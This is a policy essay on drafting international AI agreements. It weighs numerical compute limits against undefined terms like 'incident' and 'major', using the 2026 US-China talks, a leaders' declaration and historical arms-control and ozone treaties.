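These rates are more uncertain than the interval suggests. Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so they missed much of the later progress from post-training. Progress also comes in jumps, and one good idea could bring several years of expected improvement at once. Algorithms will also keep improving before the draft is signed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If efficiency improves threefold each year, developers could match it within the draft's limit about 15 months after its release, even if governments were still negotiating.

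Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty would also restrict the research behind these improvements. If that reduced the annual improvement to 1.2-fold, a run at the limit would achieve only what a run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP could at signing. This is a good answer, but it makes the limit's effectiveness depend on how officials interpret restricted research, which the draft defines partly by "general cognitive capabilities". If they read the phrase narrowly, researchers can keep improving efficiency and the limit will become outdated. Secret research and research in countries outside the treaty would have the same effect.

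The premise that definitions age is therefore true, but it doesn't show that drafters should leave terms undefined. If "safe" is undefined, officials can apply it in 2030 using the tests of 2030, but someone still has to update its meaning. A tribunal that hears one case every five years might leave "safe" further out of date than an agency that revises a numerical definition every year.

### Disputes and evasion

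Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests to show that numbers prevent disputes over wording, but the example only partly supports them. The American and Soviet governments agreed on what 150 kilotons meant, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, and their estimates could be wrong by roughly a factor of two, so a legal test of 100 kilotons might have looked like an illegal one of 200. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on better measurements.

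Inspectors of AI training could face a similar problem. If they knew only that 1,000 H100s had trained a model for 30 days, they could not tell whether the run was legal, because it would have used about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed and about 1.3 × 10^24 at 50 per cent. They could resolve this factual question by checking the data centre's records, but they could not use those records to decide what "excessively large" means.

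Precise definitions invite evasion. Scher and colleagues expect that researchers might get round an agreement that covered only machine learning by developing other kinds of AI. They therefore define AI so broadly that they suggest refining the definition to exclude spellcheckers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they cite as a precedent for limits below existing levels, illustrates the danger. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. Navies soon competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size, and governments needed another treaty in 1930 to limit them.

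But governments can evade undefined terms too. India called its nuclear explosion peaceful, and Japan called its whaling scientific. Governments had to build smaller ships to get around the naval treaty, but to get around an undefined term they may only need to describe the same activity differently. The evasion of definitions is therefore a reason to close gaps in them quickly, but a weak reason to leave terms undefined.

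### What vague wording achieved between Washington and Beijing

The recent talks between the United States and China test whether governments agree more easily if they avoid definitions. On 24 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within two days, both governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

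The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but China's state news agency kept the old name (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Otherwise the official texts that ChinaTechNews quotes are nearly identical. The difference has been harmless so far because the governments promised only to exchange views, and no company needs to know which term applies to it.

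The definition of "incident" matters more, because officials have to decide when to use the channel. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a way to report "serious" incidents, but "serious" is also undefined. He also said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times). Suppose an American company's AI agent spends six hours inside a Chinese university's network and copies nothing. American officials might consider this too minor to report. If Chinese officials then found traces of the agent, they might conclude that the United States had carried out an attack and was hiding it, which is the kind of misunderstanding the channel is meant to prevent.

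The agreement that created the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, with which The Tribune contrasts the new channel, also didn't define precisely when to use it, reserving it only for "time of emergency". The superpowers defined a duty to use such channels only in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. A vague term was good enough for a line that either side could use whenever it was worried, but a duty to call needed a more precise description.

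Trade negotiators are now the people closest to defining "incident". China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports. The negotiators may define the term differently from engineers who study AI failures.

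Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The next formal round of the dialogue is scheduled for 27 November, according to United Daily News.

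The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by super intelligence, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). If a computer reroutes a supply convoy, the first part of that statement requires a human to be involved, but the second does so only if rerouting it counts as a major action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the governments have no common text to consult.

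In 2024 the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. That promise is easier to apply because both know what a nuclear weapon is, although they could still disagree about how much a human must do in making those decisions.

Vague wording may have made all these agreements easier to reach, but there is no public evidence that the governments tried and failed to define "incident" or "major". They may have promised so little that they saw no need for definitions. The talks therefore show that states can agree to keep talking without defining their terms, but not that they could agree to limit AI that way.

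### The other leaders' declaration

"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a declaration by 22 political leaders in September, goes further than the agreement between Trump and Xi. It calls for a UN body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also calls for companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and for governments to report serious incidents to one another. The signatories represent the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (The Tribune). It probably helped that the declaration did not contain a number, because governments with such different interests might have argued over one for years.

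Still, the vague wording did not persuade the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom to join. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). He objected to the scheme itself, so making the wording vaguer or clearer would not have satisfied him.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but asked for practical measures. He wants licensing rules that force companies to "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" before developing or releasing them. This demand is much stricter than the leaders' calls, but its terms are just as undefined. An official who took "guarantee" literally could never license an advanced model, since no test can prove one safe, while another official might accept a signed promise from the company.

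### Designs between a fixed definition and none

Definitions that may become outdated can go in a technical annex, if members can amend it more easily than the treaty. In the Korea Times article *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect recommends that governments agree on a shared vocabulary for AI risk before adopting binding rules. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which contained common definitions but no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added the limits two years later. The convention's definitions were loose; for example, it defined "adverse effects" partly as changes with "significant deleterious effects". The protocol could bind governments more tightly because it had an annex listing eight chemicals.

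Under the protocol, members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the new limits bind even those who voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let members lower the 10^24 FLOP limit by vote but require ratification to restrict a new kind of research. But states would lose their veto over later limits, and Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to accept that. Leaving definitions to an annex can also become an excuse for delay. The MIRI draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written.

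If the concern is that the strongest or nearest party will define an undefined term, a treaty or standard can name someone else to decide by a deadline. This would suit a phrase such as OpenAI's "sufficient safeguards", because the company has not said who judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The result can depend on what happens when the deadline is missed. Suppose an agency has 60 days to decide applications from 100 companies, and each of its five teams needs 20 days per application. It can decide only 15 in time. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the other 85 models go ahead unexamined. If it counts as refusal, a government can stop a project by keeping the agency short of staff. Under either rule, members also have to accept decisions they dislike.

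A default ban is another response to the same premise. It keeps an activity illegal until the parties agree on a definition of what they will permit. Companies that want to proceed can't profit from the lack of a definition, so they have a reason to help write one. But harmless projects have to wait, and any member that prefers the ban can preserve it by rejecting every definition. Finke's five-year agreement gives opponents of limits the equivalent power, because it ends unless members renew it. A default ban also makes it harder to get governments to sign, and its drafters still have to define what is banned, which is easiest to do with a number.

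Scheduled reviews are another way to keep a computing limit from becoming outdated, but they have to be frequent. If efficiency triples every year, the computing needed for a given level of ability halves in about seven and a half months, and if efficiency grows sixfold, it halves in less than five. Members who met once a year would always be behind, and each meeting would give them another chance to weaken the limit.

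The parties could instead write into the treaty that the limit falls by two thirds each year unless they vote to stop it. The limit would then be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. If efficiency had improved only 1.8-fold a year, a limit of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP would have been strict enough, and the treaty would be banning some training unnecessarily. Finke's trade-off applies here because everyone can verify that a date has passed, but the date may be a poor guide to the danger.

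Drafters can use a different design for each term. Limits on training are well suited to numbers in a frequently reviewed annex, because inspectors apply them often and efficiency keeps changing. Exceptions for unusual projects are better left to a named decider, who should have to give reasons. For the incident channel, the United States and China could list a few events that they must report within 24 hours, such as an AI agent breaking into a network in the other country, and let either side call about anything else.
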